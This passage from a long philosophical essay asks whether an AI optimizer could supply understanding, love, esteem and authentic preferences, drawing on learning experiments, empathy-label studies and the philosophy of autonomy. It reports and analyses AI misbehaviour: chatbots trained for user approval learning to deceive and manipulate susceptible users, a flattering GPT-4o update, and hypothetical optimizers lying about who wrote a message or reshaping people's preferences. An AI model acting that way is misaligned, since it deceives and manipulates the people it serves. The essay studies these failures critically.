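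Students probably learned less with GPT Base because they copied its answers. The most common message they sent it was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues tested GPT Base, it got the problems right only 51 per cent of the time. If students had studied its wrong solutions, they should have repeated the faulty reasoning in the exam, but the researchers found no sign that they did. Students also lost about as many practice marks to the chatbot's arithmetic errors as to its logical errors, although they should have been able to catch the arithmetic errors. Newer models make far fewer such mistakes, which would improve the practice marks of students who copy but would hardly make them think more.

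Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of these two differences. The analysis of errors suggests that withholding answers mattered more.

Students also misjudged how much they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam, though they hadn't. Psychologists have found the same overconfidence about everyday objects. For example, people often think they understand how pedals drive a bicycle when they don't. An optimizer meant to improve students' understanding may increase their confidence instead if it asks them whether they understand and gives them more of whatever makes them say yes.

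### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a smaller experiment on adults. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors in code, reading code, and explaining the ideas behind Trio.

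The programmers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation. On average the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance, although all of them completed both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

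The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which Shen and Tamkin plausibly attribute to programmers with AI running into fewer errors during the tasks. The typical programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio worked, so the programmers who had to fix them learned it. Not all effort helped. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it in took longer but scored no better on the quiz.

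Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI group by how people had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
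| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods. Those who asked about concepts might have learned a lot anyway, and Anthropic does not claim that the methods caused the scores. Still, the two people with the highest average had the complete answer before they asked their questions, so getting the answer first does not seem to rule out understanding it.

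The participants had little reason to learn Trio, since they received a flat fee and the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. Someone who needed the library for her job might have used the assistant differently. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so we don't know how much either group would have remembered a month later.

### When AI help works

In other experiments, AI help has improved learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a mathematics experiment with 274 participants. Those who received help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who received no help. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, though the difference may be due to chance. ChatGPT's help consisted of worked solutions, so these participants learned from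 being shown the answer. But the experiment compared AI help with no help, which is an easier test than comparing it with a textbook.

A trial in an undergraduate physics course was a harder test because it compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class, in which students work on problems during the lesson instead of just listening to a lecture. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* reports that the students with the tutor learned more, in less time, and felt more engaged. According to gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations*, high school students did better on a final test after using a tutor that tailored the problems to each of them. That report is second-hand and the effect is modest, but this kind of help leaves students to solve the problems themselves.

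Reviews of the research reach different conclusions. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Supported Instruction on Student Learning in STEM* cites several earlier reviews that found gains, but those reviews cover many kinds of software, including tutoring systems built for teaching, which are quite different from a chatbot that will do the homework. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* is hopeful about tutoring platforms that use generative AI, though it also mentions the danger of dependence. FutureEd is more worried, and discusses *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper not yet peer reviewed, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

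The evidence supports the crowding-out claim better here than in professional Go, probably because the Turkish students, unlike Go players at a tournament, could earn marks for work that a chatbot did for them, and many did so instead of practicing. It is harder to say how common this is outside experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure what people learn but not at the scale of current AI use, while records of everyday use cover that scale but show only what people got done. It concludes that nobody has yet shown that AI is eroding learning at scale.

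These experiments don't show whether understanding is worth less when it comes without effort. The students who copied from GPT Base understood the mathematics less well afterwards, which is enough to explain what was wrong with copying. To find out whether effort matters in itself, we would have to compare two people who understand something equally well, one of whom learned it easily. They would score the same on any exam, so we have to settle the question by argument.

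### Understanding overnight

Suppose a student goes to bed knowing the formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n but not why it holds, and a machine alters her brain while she sleeps. In the morning she can do everything on Hills's list. She can follow the two-row explanation, put it in her own words, use the same reasoning to add the numbers from 7 to 34, and see why it doesn't work for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

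The student seems able to understand the formula even though she did nothing to find out about it. If someone asks her why it holds, she can give the argument and check every step, and the argument is just as good however it got into her head. Keith Lehrer's example of Mr Truetemp might appear to count against this, but she is much better off than Truetemp. A surgeon has secretly given him a device that produces correct beliefs about the temperature, and Lehrer thinks he still doesn't know the temperature, because he has no idea why he has these beliefs or whether to trust them.

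The case is less simple outside mathematics. Suppose a woman's house burned down because of faulty wiring, and the machine gives her an understanding of why it happened. She can explain how the wiring started the fire and what would have prevented it, but she has no evidence for any of this. Kvanvig requires a person's grasp to fit the evidence she has, and Duncan Pritchard requires it to come from a reliable source. The machine could meet both requirements by implanting only explanations it had carefully checked and giving her the fire inspector's report. Both requirements protect her against bad reasoning and lucky accidents, but neither requires her to work for what she understands.

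Pritchard's argument, by contrast, gives the student's own contribution a role. He thinks understanding is valuable for its own sake because it is always a cognitive achievement. Much knowledge is not an achievement, since someone who is told a fact owes most of the credit for knowing it to the person who told her. To understand something, a person has to overcome an obstacle or use significant cognitive ability. If this is why understanding matters, the implanted student seems to lack what makes it valuable, because the credit belongs to the machine.

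But for Pritchard, using significant ability is enough, and she does that at breakfast when she adds up the numbers from 7 to 34. The ability is hers just as perfect pitch belongs to a musician born with it. She can't take credit for having learned why the formula holds, and on Bradford's account of achievement she gets none, because she did nothing to bring it about. Her understanding of the formula isn't necessarily worth less as a result.

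Another objection is that understanding isn't always an achievement. J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon point out that a person can understand why her tumble dryer isn't working just by noticing that it is unplugged. They conclude that only the understanding of large subjects, with many connected parts, is distinctively valuable. Pritchard could accept this and say that understanding a large subject is always demanding.

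How much effort an idea takes to understand depends on who explains it. Students now learn in a year or two the calculus that took the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century decades to work out. Newton achieved far more than these students do, but it would be strange to say that a good textbook makes their understanding of calculus less valuable, or to give them a worse one to make it more valuable.

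A student with a textbook still has to see the point for herself, as Zagzebski says, and the machine takes even that away. This difference is real but fairly narrow. The implanted student sees the point whenever she thinks about the formula, but she never had the moment of seeing it for the first time. Many people count such moments among the best in their intellectual lives, and she could reasonably regret missing this one. That moment is still a separate good from understanding.

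She may also have missed things that people pick up while learning something else. A student who spends an afternoon on the formula may discover that drawing a picture helps her, or that she tends to give up too early. The programmers who had to fix their own errors seem to have become better at finding errors. A machine that used Hills's list as its objective would leave these things out, which is the omission objection on a small scale. The remedy is to have the machine implant them too, which seems possible.

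Pritchard suggests that understanding is what people seek when they inquire. Someone who learns that the moon causes the tides will keep asking questions until she sees how. If she has wondered about the tides for years and an optimizer lets her wake up understanding them, she may be delighted, though she might have preferred to work it out herself. If she has never wondered about them, the optimizer has answered a question she didn't have. Wayne Riggs thinks that understanding even a trivial subject adds something to a person's intellectual life. Perhaps it does, but an optimizer wouldn't do much for people by giving them explanations they had never wanted. It would do better to ask what they are curious about, and whether they want the answer or a hint.

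So understanding is more like sleep than like a marathon, because a pill for it is conceivable even if nobody can make one. The impossibility claim is true of working something out for oneself but false of understanding it. If a person who is given understanding ready-made loses something, it is mostly the achievement of working it out, and the value of that achievement varies from case to case, as it did with the crossword and the cure.

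An optimizer whose goal is for people to understand things therefore has no general reason to keep explanations from them. GPT Tutor withheld answers because students who can get the answer tend to stop thinking about the problem. If a clear explanation would teach a particular student just as well as working the problem out, she loses no understanding by getting it. Most mathematicians would presumably welcome a machine that could make the Navier–Stokes proof clear to them. Only those who had hoped to explain it themselves would have a reason to mind.

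## Love and recognition: potions, matchmakers and AI companions

A pill for understanding would give a student roughly what a good teacher gives her. Storytellers have long imagined a similar shortcut to love, and it tends to go badly. In medieval legend, the knight Tristan is escorting the princess Isolde to marry his uncle, King Mark, when they accidentally drink a potion meant for her and Mark. They fall in love at once. In the poet Béroul's version, the potion wears off after three years.

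Some medieval writers valued love less when it came from a potion. Chrétien de Troyes wrote in a song that he had never drunk Tristan's potion but loved better than Tristan did, because his love came from his own heart and will. *Sartre et le mythe tristanien* (2019), which examines a little-known article by Jean-Paul Sartre, proposes defining medieval courtly love in general as love that involves free choice.

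### What the potion leaves out

Suppose Tom is in love with Clara and puts a potion in her tea. She becomes devoted to him, laughs at his jokes and nurses him when he has flu. Tom wanted Clara to love him, and in some sense she does, but most people in his place would feel they hadn't got what they wanted. They wanted a free response, meaning an attitude that another person forms for her own reasons, not one that someone else produces in her.

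Sartre wrote that if Tristan and Isolde fall madly in love because of a potion, "they are less interesting". HuffPost's *Sartre on Love, Sexual Desire and Relationships* explains that the potion cuts out their consciousness, when what a lover wants is another person's conscious freedom to want him. A vow wouldn't satisfy him, since nobody wants to hear that his wife loves him because she once promised to. The lover wants his partner to be free to stop loving him, but he also wants to be sure that she never will. The blog That Which quotes Sartre's phrase for this paradox, the attempt to "possess a freedom as freedom". In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre concluded that all love is doomed to fail, though Gibson (2019) argues in *Sartre and the Possibility of Authentic Love* that he was too pessimistic. A lover could want his partner's free response and live without a guarantee that it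 will last.

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason why lovers want something like a guarantee. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), he argues that a friend has to be robustly attentive to your needs, not just accidentally attentive. If a man visits a friend in hospital every day because the hospital is next to his gym, and would stop if the gym moved, the patient gets the visits but not much of a friendship. Pettit thinks we want to be able to rely on other people to treat us well, not just be lucky in how they treat us.

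Béroul's potion fails this test because it runs out. A permanent potion is harder to rule out, because Clara would go on loving Tom through illness and bankruptcy, more dependably than most spouses do. If only robustness mattered, the potion would improve on ordinary love. A defender of Pettit can answer that Tom would be relying on the potion and not on Clara. That seems right, but it brings in Sartre's thought that the love has to be Clara's own. It also seems that love can be too robust. In *Restating the claims*, a reply to his critics, Pettit describes Federica Gregoratto's argument that his account should also identify the pathologies of romantic love. A love that would survive anything Tom did to Clara, including drugging her, looks like one of those pathologies.

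Sartre compared the lover to the master in G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). In Hegel's story, two people fight to the death because each wants the other to acknowledge him as independent. The winner spares the loser and makes him a slave, since "you don't get recognition from corpses" (*Masters Slaves and Meanings*, Philosophy Now). The slave acknowledges his master, but the acknowledgement is worth very little to the master because he doesn't regard the slave as someone whose opinion counts.

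*What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025) argues that the main thing wrong with Hegel's master is that he dominates a slave. Hegel's own complaint, that the master fails on his own terms, is secondary. Likewise, what Tom did to Clara is much worse than his own disappointment with drugged love.

Love differs from achievement and understanding because it depends on another person's agency. When a machine gives the doctor her cure, only her own agency is missing, and nobody else is worse off. Tom's romance lacks Clara's agency, so giving him that good means overriding her.

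An optimizer that measured love by counting devoted couples might put a love drug in the water supply. Its designer could add that love caused by a drug doesn't count. The optimizer would then leave Clara alone, but only because drugging her wouldn't raise its score. If somebody invented a subtler treatment that satisfied the definition, it would use that instead. Clara needs a rule that protects her regardless of what Tom would gain.

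### From the potion to the party

Most ways of helping Tom are less crude than a potion. An optimizer that has read everything Clara has ever posted might use an earpiece to feed him compliments she will like and opinions he doesn't hold. Unlike with the potion, Clara makes up her own mind, but she does so based on a false picture of Tom. In his place, Sartre's lover would get a free response to a performance, and Hegel's master would hear praise meant for someone else. Clara's love probably fails Pettit's test too, since it may not last once Tom stops using the earpiece.

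Coaching can also work by changing Tom, and friends have always coached each other this way. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomized trial in which people replying to someone in distress received suggestions from an AI as they wrote. They expressed more empathy than a control group, especially if they had previously struggled to do so, and showed no sign of relying too heavily on the tool. If Tom learns to ask Clara questions and listen to the answers, and keeps doing so without the earpiece, her impression of him is accurate.

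Now suppose the optimizer gives Tom no lines. It has information about a million people and predicts that Clara is one of the few who would freely come to love him. All it does is tell him that she goes to a pottery class on Thursdays. Finally, suppose a party host thinks Tom and Clara might get on and introduces them.

None of the three philosophers discussed this series, so the verdicts below are inferences from what they wrote.

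| | Sartre | Hegel | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potion | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed, but a permanent potion is hard to exclude |
| Flattering coaching | Spoiled: she loves a performance | Spoiled: her praise is for someone else | Destroyed if it would end with the coaching |
| Predicting who will love him | Doubtful: he treats her as a known quantity | Intact | Intact |
| Introduction at a party | Intact, but never secure | Intact | Intact, if she comes to care robustly |

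The prediction is the hard case because the optimizer has done nothing to Clara. She thinks the same of Tom as she would have if they had met by chance. A grandmother who correctly predicts that two people will get on doesn't make their love less free, and it is hard to see why a more accurate predictor would. If Sartre would be uneasy about this, his objection would be to Tom's attitude, not to Clara's love.

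But an optimizer that can predict people can also choose what to try on them. Suppose it predicts that Clara would not care for Tom if they met at pottery. It searches ten thousand other possible meetings and finds that she would fall for him in the week after her father's funeral if he were carrying her father's favourite novel. It sends Tom to meet her that week with the book. Nobody has drugged Clara, and her only false belief about Tom may be that the book is a coincidence. Yet she could never have settled the matter by refusing him, because whenever the optimizer predicted a refusal, it moved on to another meeting.

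The line seems to fall between two kinds of search the matchmaker might do. When the optimizer searches among people for someone who would love Tom, it respects those who wouldn't, because it leaves them alone. When it searches among approaches until it finds one that Clara would accept, it treats her refusal as an obstacle. The difference is one of degree, because Tom also searches a little when he picks a restaurant she will like. Foreknowledge may raise further worries about control. It helps to ask whether Clara's love would survive her learning how they met. She would probably be amused to hear that the host had planned the introduction, but she might well leave if she learned about the ten thousand meetings.

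### The same message with a different label

Many people now turn to software for some of what Tom wanted from Clara. Users of the app Replika, for example, form friendships or even romances with a chatbot. Recent surveys suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

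A companion of this kind overrides nobody's will, at least if it has no mind of its own. If it has one, it begins to resemble the drugged Clara, because its makers trained it to be affectionate. It gives the user attention that no person has chosen to give. Psychologists have tested how much people mind this by showing them the same message with different labels.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, had people describe a difficult situation and then receive a reply from a person or from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies, but people felt less heard when a reply was labeled as coming from an AI, regardless of who had written it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that when the labels were correct, people felt equally heard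 by the AI and by a person.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, but participants who were told that a person had written theirs found them more empathic and supportive and felt better after reading them. In the first study, with 725 people, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated that study for a university class with a newer model and 272 usable participants. Participants rated the replies about 9.2 out of 10 when they thought a person had written them and 8.5 when they thought an AI had, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation.

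The size of the discount depended on the kind of reply. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference when the AI's replies stressed understanding, but it mattered when they claimed to share the person's feelings or to care about them. The researchers also let people choose between an immediate AI reply and a slower human one, and many waited for the human. Some chose to wait even when a person would only read what they had written and not reply.

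Later experiments by Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), reported in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found only limited evidence that people rate advice lower when it is labelled as AI-written. In the first, 641 people rated advice for someone facing a break-up. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality when labelled as written by a person and 3.91 when labelled as written by an AI. Advice that people had written averaged 3.64 and 3.52 under the same labels. The label's effect was too weak to meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance, and a second experiment with 500 people didn't change their conclusion. But the participants were judging advice to somebody else and hadn't told anyone about their own troubles, so they may not have cared much who was listening.

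Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, truthfully labelled replies as human or AI and let people choose which to receive. Across four studies, people chose a human reply between 57 and 62 per cent of the time, but they rated the AI replies they chose higher than the human ones. This held even when people wrote about events in their own lives, although the researchers had paid strangers to write the human replies in that case.

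### Is the discount a prejudice?

Some of the lower ratings people give to empathy they believe comes from AI probably reflect a general aversion to algorithms. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis and colleagues (2024) found that an AI label lowered ratings of both the empathy and the reliability of medical advice by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though reliability doesn't depend on whether the writer felt anything. Ratings fell just as much when the advice was labeled as coming from a human working with AI, which is hard to explain if people only missed having a person involved. Wenger and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants may have had a general aversion to algorithms.

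Another common explanation is that we value sympathy because the other person has put time and effort into it. Wenger and colleagues found some support for this, since people felt more heard when they thought a reply had taken more effort. But the same people thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. Either they misunderstood what producing a reply involves for a chatbot, or they were only describing how the reply read.

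Still, prejudice doesn't explain why, in Rubin and colleagues' work, the discount fell mainly on replies that offered shared feeling and care. A paraphrase can show that someone's account came across accurately, whether a person or an AI wrote the paraphrase. But "I'm so sorry, my heart aches for you" comforts largely because it is evidence that somebody's heart aches. A reader who lowers its score after learning that nobody felt this is correcting a mistake. Dislike of the wording also can't explain why people waited for a person to read what they had written when that person would send no reply.

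These studies also show how an optimizer could go wrong. In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, the people who felt most cared for had received a machine's message that they believed came from a person. An optimizer that maximized their ratings would therefore lie about who was writing. Its users would feel that someone cared about them when no one did, as they would in a small experience machine.

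A companion's attention may also fail Pettit's test, because the company that runs the companion can change it overnight. In early 2023 Replika's makers cut back its erotic role-play, and some users said they felt they had lost a partner. A companion that no company controlled would have a similar problem if it were an optimizer. Hurley, in a review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, recalls the charge by Bernard Williams and others that people who choose their actions by an impersonal ranking of outcomes are alienated from love and friendship. An optimizer that comforts a widow because comforting her ranks highest would stop if something else ranked higher. It may never need to stop, since it can talk to millions of people at once, but its attention to her would still depend on the ranking.

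### People who say they are well served

None of this makes the users foolish. A woman who knows that her companion is software and likes telling it about her day has no false belief to correct. Late at night, she may have nobody else to talk to, or may prefer not to wake a friend, yet critics tend to compare the companion with a good friend.

There is some evidence that such people benefit. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six studies with 3,341 American workers who were dealing with rudeness or minor slights. Those who received support from an AI were less afraid that the helper would think badly of them, and this improved how they felt. The paper also cites De Freitas and colleagues, who found that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. *The role of socio-emotional attributes in enhancing human-AI collaboration*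 reports that 74 per cent of Replika users in one study said its expressions of care and love had significantly improved their mood. That figure is second-hand, and the sample presumably left out people who had stopped using Replika because they found it useless.

We know less about what happens over months. Raveendhran and Foulk measured feelings straight after the conversation. Zhao mentions an earlier survey in which heavier users of Character.AI companions had lower well-being, but unhappy people may simply seek out companions. The psychologist Desmond Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that he worries about "emotional offloading", in which people who always take their problems to an AI never learn to handle them or to rely on each other. This is the crowding-out claim again, and it has not yet been established. Ong praises ElliQ, a robot for older people that prompts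 them to ring their relatives.

It seems that AI companions supply comfort, which is a real good, and that this comfort doesn't depend on anyone's free response. Someone who wants only comfort loses nothing by getting it from a machine. But if companions feel nothing, they don't supply love, and the impossibility claim holds for love. A person who wants to be loved still needs another person, and a companion could make it easier or harder for her to find one.

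### Esteem for everyone

The people in Raveendhran and Foulk's studies could relax with an AI because they didn't expect it to judge them. For the same reason, its admiration isn't worth much, since only something that could think badly of your poem can think well of it.

Chatbots also treat everybody much alike. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues sorted empathic language into ten tactics, such as validating a person's feelings and paraphrasing what they said, and found that models consistently combine them into one well-liked template. A template may be fine for someone who wants comfort. A nurse comforts frightened patients by saying similar things to all of them. But when a poet discovers that her editor calls every manuscript "luminous", she realizes that she learned nothing about hers from the word.

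Not all recognition works this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on recognition describes one form as treating someone as a free and equal agent. An optimizer could give everyone that kind of respect without reducing anyone's share. Esteem is for something particular a person has done or become. It doesn't have to be rare, since a teacher can give the whole class top marks if they all did well. But she must have been prepared to give lower marks, and a top mark isn't esteem if students can get it just by asking.

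Suppose an optimizer nevertheless tries to give every amateur poet a thousand sincere admirers. It could make readers admire whatever it showed them by altering their tastes, much as the potion altered Clara's feelings. It would do better as a matchmaker, sending each poem to readers who would freely like it. Even then it can't satisfy every poet, because poets compete for readers' limited time.

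## Authenticity: preferences made by someone else

An optimizer that altered readers' tastes to win admirers for a poet would give her admiration that nobody had freely formed. The readers would love poems they used to find dull, and they might be glad of the change. The philosopher Alfred Mele invented a case that helps show what, if anything, is wrong with their position.

### Ann and Beth

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele describes two philosophers at the same university. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other parts of her life, and she has thought carefully for years about why. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann. When he can't persuade her, he secretly has psychologists find out what drives Ann, and has brainwashers give Beth the same values overnight and erase any that compete with them. Beth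 now works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much. If she asks herself whether this is how she wants to live, she concludes that it is.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), an autonomous person lives by motives that are her own and not the product of manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive a person's own. Harry Frankfurt's answer is structural, which means that it depends only on how her desires fit together now. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to be moved by that desire. On Frankfurt's account, a person acts freely when she acts on a desire that she wholeheartedly wants to move her. (He was writing about free will, but others took up his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.)

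Beth wants to write philosophy, wants that desire to move her, and feels no conflict about it. She therefore passes Frankfurt's test, as does Ann, whose desires now have the same structure. Some philosophers accept this result. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life From Legacy*, argues that manipulation cases do not undermine accounts like Frankfurt's. Matheson, in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, proposes a different structural test, on which a person owns a desire if it belongs to a coherent set of her psychological states or is partly based on such a set. Beth's new values fit well with one another but badly with her memories of defending her old life, so she might fail Matheson's test on the first morning and pass it some years later.

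As Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling*, historical accounts hold that a person's autonomy depends on how she came to have her desires as well as on her current state of mind. Mele thinks that Beth lacks autonomy with respect to the values her brainwashers gave her, because they bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life.

John Christman gave a more exact condition in 1991, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if

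- she did not resist its development when she paid attention to that process, or would not have resisted had she paid attention;
- her lack of resistance was not, or would not have been, due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- the self-reflection involved is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

A man who loves jazz because his father played it every Sunday may never have noticed the taste forming, but he would hardly have resisted it if he had. Beth, however, would have resisted the brainwashing. Even if the brainwashers had first sedated her so that she watched the process calmly, the second condition would still disqualify her new desires.

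It is less clear what Christman's later version implies about Beth. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, sets it out as five conditions. Two concern competence and require that the person be able to act on the value and to reflect critically on it. The other three together require that if she reflected at length and without distortion on how she came to have the value, she would not be alienated from it. Being alienated would mean feeling and judging that the value has no place in an acceptable story of her life.

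This version depends on how she would react now, and the new Beth might be furious with the dean but still love her work. Quante objects that Christman doesn't say how much alienation is too much, and that if only deep alienation counts, the test is too weak. To exclude Beth, Christman could say that the brainwashing distorts her reflection, because it erased the values that would have led her to object.

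That also explains why history matters more here than it did for the student who woke up understanding a formula. She could check every step of the argument herself, so it didn't matter how she came to understand it. Beth can check her new values only against standards that came with them, and she would be just as satisfied if the dean had made her love golf.

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch separates two values that people mean by "autonomy". Sovereignty is having the final say over one's life, and non-alienation is living in line with one's deep commitments. If Enoch is on a diet he cares about and his son takes away his dessert, the son brings Enoch's life closer to Enoch's commitments but overrides his sovereignty. The dean also overrode Beth's sovereignty, but he changed her commitments to fit the life he had chosen for her. She now lives in line with those commitments, which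 may be why the case is so hard to judge from her point of view.

### Why an optimizer would teach the fox to hate grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour, though nobody has brainwashed him. Jon Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* from this story and used the story to describe adaptive preferences, which change without the person noticing because of what is out of reach. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

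If the fox has really stopped wanting grapes, their absence doesn't frustrate him. On a theory that measures how well off he is by whether he gets what he wants, he is no worse off without them. Elster thought this made satisfaction a poor measure of how well a society treats its members, since what people can get may already have shaped what they want.

An optimizer rewarded for satisfaction could use the fox's trick on purpose. People are satisfied when what they have matches what they want, and the optimizer can change either one. It could build the fox a ladder or make him dislike grapes. If the ladder takes more time and materials, the optimizer will put much of its effort into changing what the fox wants.

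### Whose preferences count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem for AI systems. In the standard mathematical model, an agent acts in a series of steps, and a fixed reward function determines its reward at each step. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, meaning everything that affects how she evaluates events, including her beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change this state, and the reward for the same event can depend on it. A designer therefore has to decide which state's evaluations to use.

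Suppose Nina wants to play the violin in an amateur orchestra. For the next two months, her AI assistant can either coach her or show her comedies that make fun of orchestras. Coaching gives her 4 units of satisfaction a month and doesn't change her preferences. A month of comedies is worth only 1 unit to her at first, but by the second month she has lost interest in the violin and would rate any month of comedies at 6.

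| Preferences that count | Coaching | Comedies |
|---|---|---|
| Initial (those she starts with) | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Current (those she has each month) | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Final (those she ends with) | 4 + 4 = 8 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

An assistant that maximizes satisfaction as measured by Nina's final preferences shows her the comedies. One that uses her current preferences coaches her, because coaching scores higher by a small margin. If we add a third month, coaching totals 12 and the comedies total 13, so this assistant also shows her the comedies.

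Carroll and colleagues' own example has the same pattern. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he rates at −100 the first time and at +100 once they have made him a conspiracy theorist. If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step, showing him the theories gives a higher total from the third step onwards. They also prove more generally that a system that scores steps this way and plans far enough ahead will bring about a permanent change of preference if the changed person would give higher ratings on average in the long run.

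Relying on people's initial preferences can trap them, even though it looks like the safe choice. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he drifts away. A therapy chatbot that used a client's initial preferences could encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

Satisfying someone's initial preferences can even make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that maximizes his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, however unhappy he is.

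Carroll and colleagues think some of these choices resemble how real systems are trained. A recommender system trained to maximize clicks over time records each click as it happens, so it uses something close to current preferences. Developers usually train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers, which is closer to using final preferences because an answer may sway the person before she judges it. This could help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

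They consider five other objectives, and each has its own problem. A designer could use the preferences Nina would have had without the assistant, but then the assistant couldn't help her improve on them. Forbidding any change in her preferences might leave the assistant able to do almost nothing. An assistant that considers only the next step has no reason to work toward changing her preferences, but it may still choose clickbait that she enjoys today and regrets later. The designer could also declare one set of preferences correct, but somebody would have to know which set that is.

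The last objective, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows the assistant to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences Nina could come to have. This rules out the comedies, because the Nina who wants to play the violin would rather be left alone. But it may also rule out the coaching. A Nina who had come to dislike the violin might prefer no coaching, and that would be enough to block it, even though only the assistant could have created those preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings their rule would permit only inaction.

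They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can produce the opposite intuition. Suppose Bob dreads a difficult history course, and the system gets him to take it. He rates the first week at −100 and every later week at +100, because he has learned to enjoy history. Most people would be happy for Bob. We can't tell the course from the conspiracy theories by the ratings alone, because they leave out how each one changed his mind. An objective could refer to the past as well as to his ratings, but its designer would have to say which ways of changing someone's mind are acceptable.

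Later experiments suggest the incentive is real. In work presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and others trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, a chatbot learned to single them out and behave normally with everyone else. Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones. But in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered real users, and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. This evidence concerns what people approve of in a conversation, not how much a chatbot changes what they want over months or years. That long-term effect is also a separate question from how often users let an assistant make their value judgements for them.

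### Nobody chose their own parents

The historical accounts may seem to make ordinary values inauthentic too. Perhaps Nina wants to play the violin because her mother did. Beth's old love of a varied life also came from somewhere, perhaps from relaxed parents or a novel she happened to read at fifteen. If her new values aren't hers because other people put them there, it is hard to see how her old ones could have been hers.

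It doesn't help to say that Beth thought about her old values and approved of them, because she must have judged them by standards that she either picked up from other people or chose by still earlier standards. Eventually we reach a small child who chose nothing. Frankfurt's account faces a similar regress. It holds that a desire is a person's own only when she approves of it from a higher level, but manipulation may have produced that approval too, so it seems to need approval from a still higher level.

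Some philosophers use this line of thought to argue that nobody is responsible for anything in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. According to Gabriel De Marco, they usually start with a case in which a surgeon manipulates someone into doing something, and the person doesn't seem responsible for it. They then claim that there is no relevant difference between this person and anyone else in such a world, and conclude that nobody else is responsible either.

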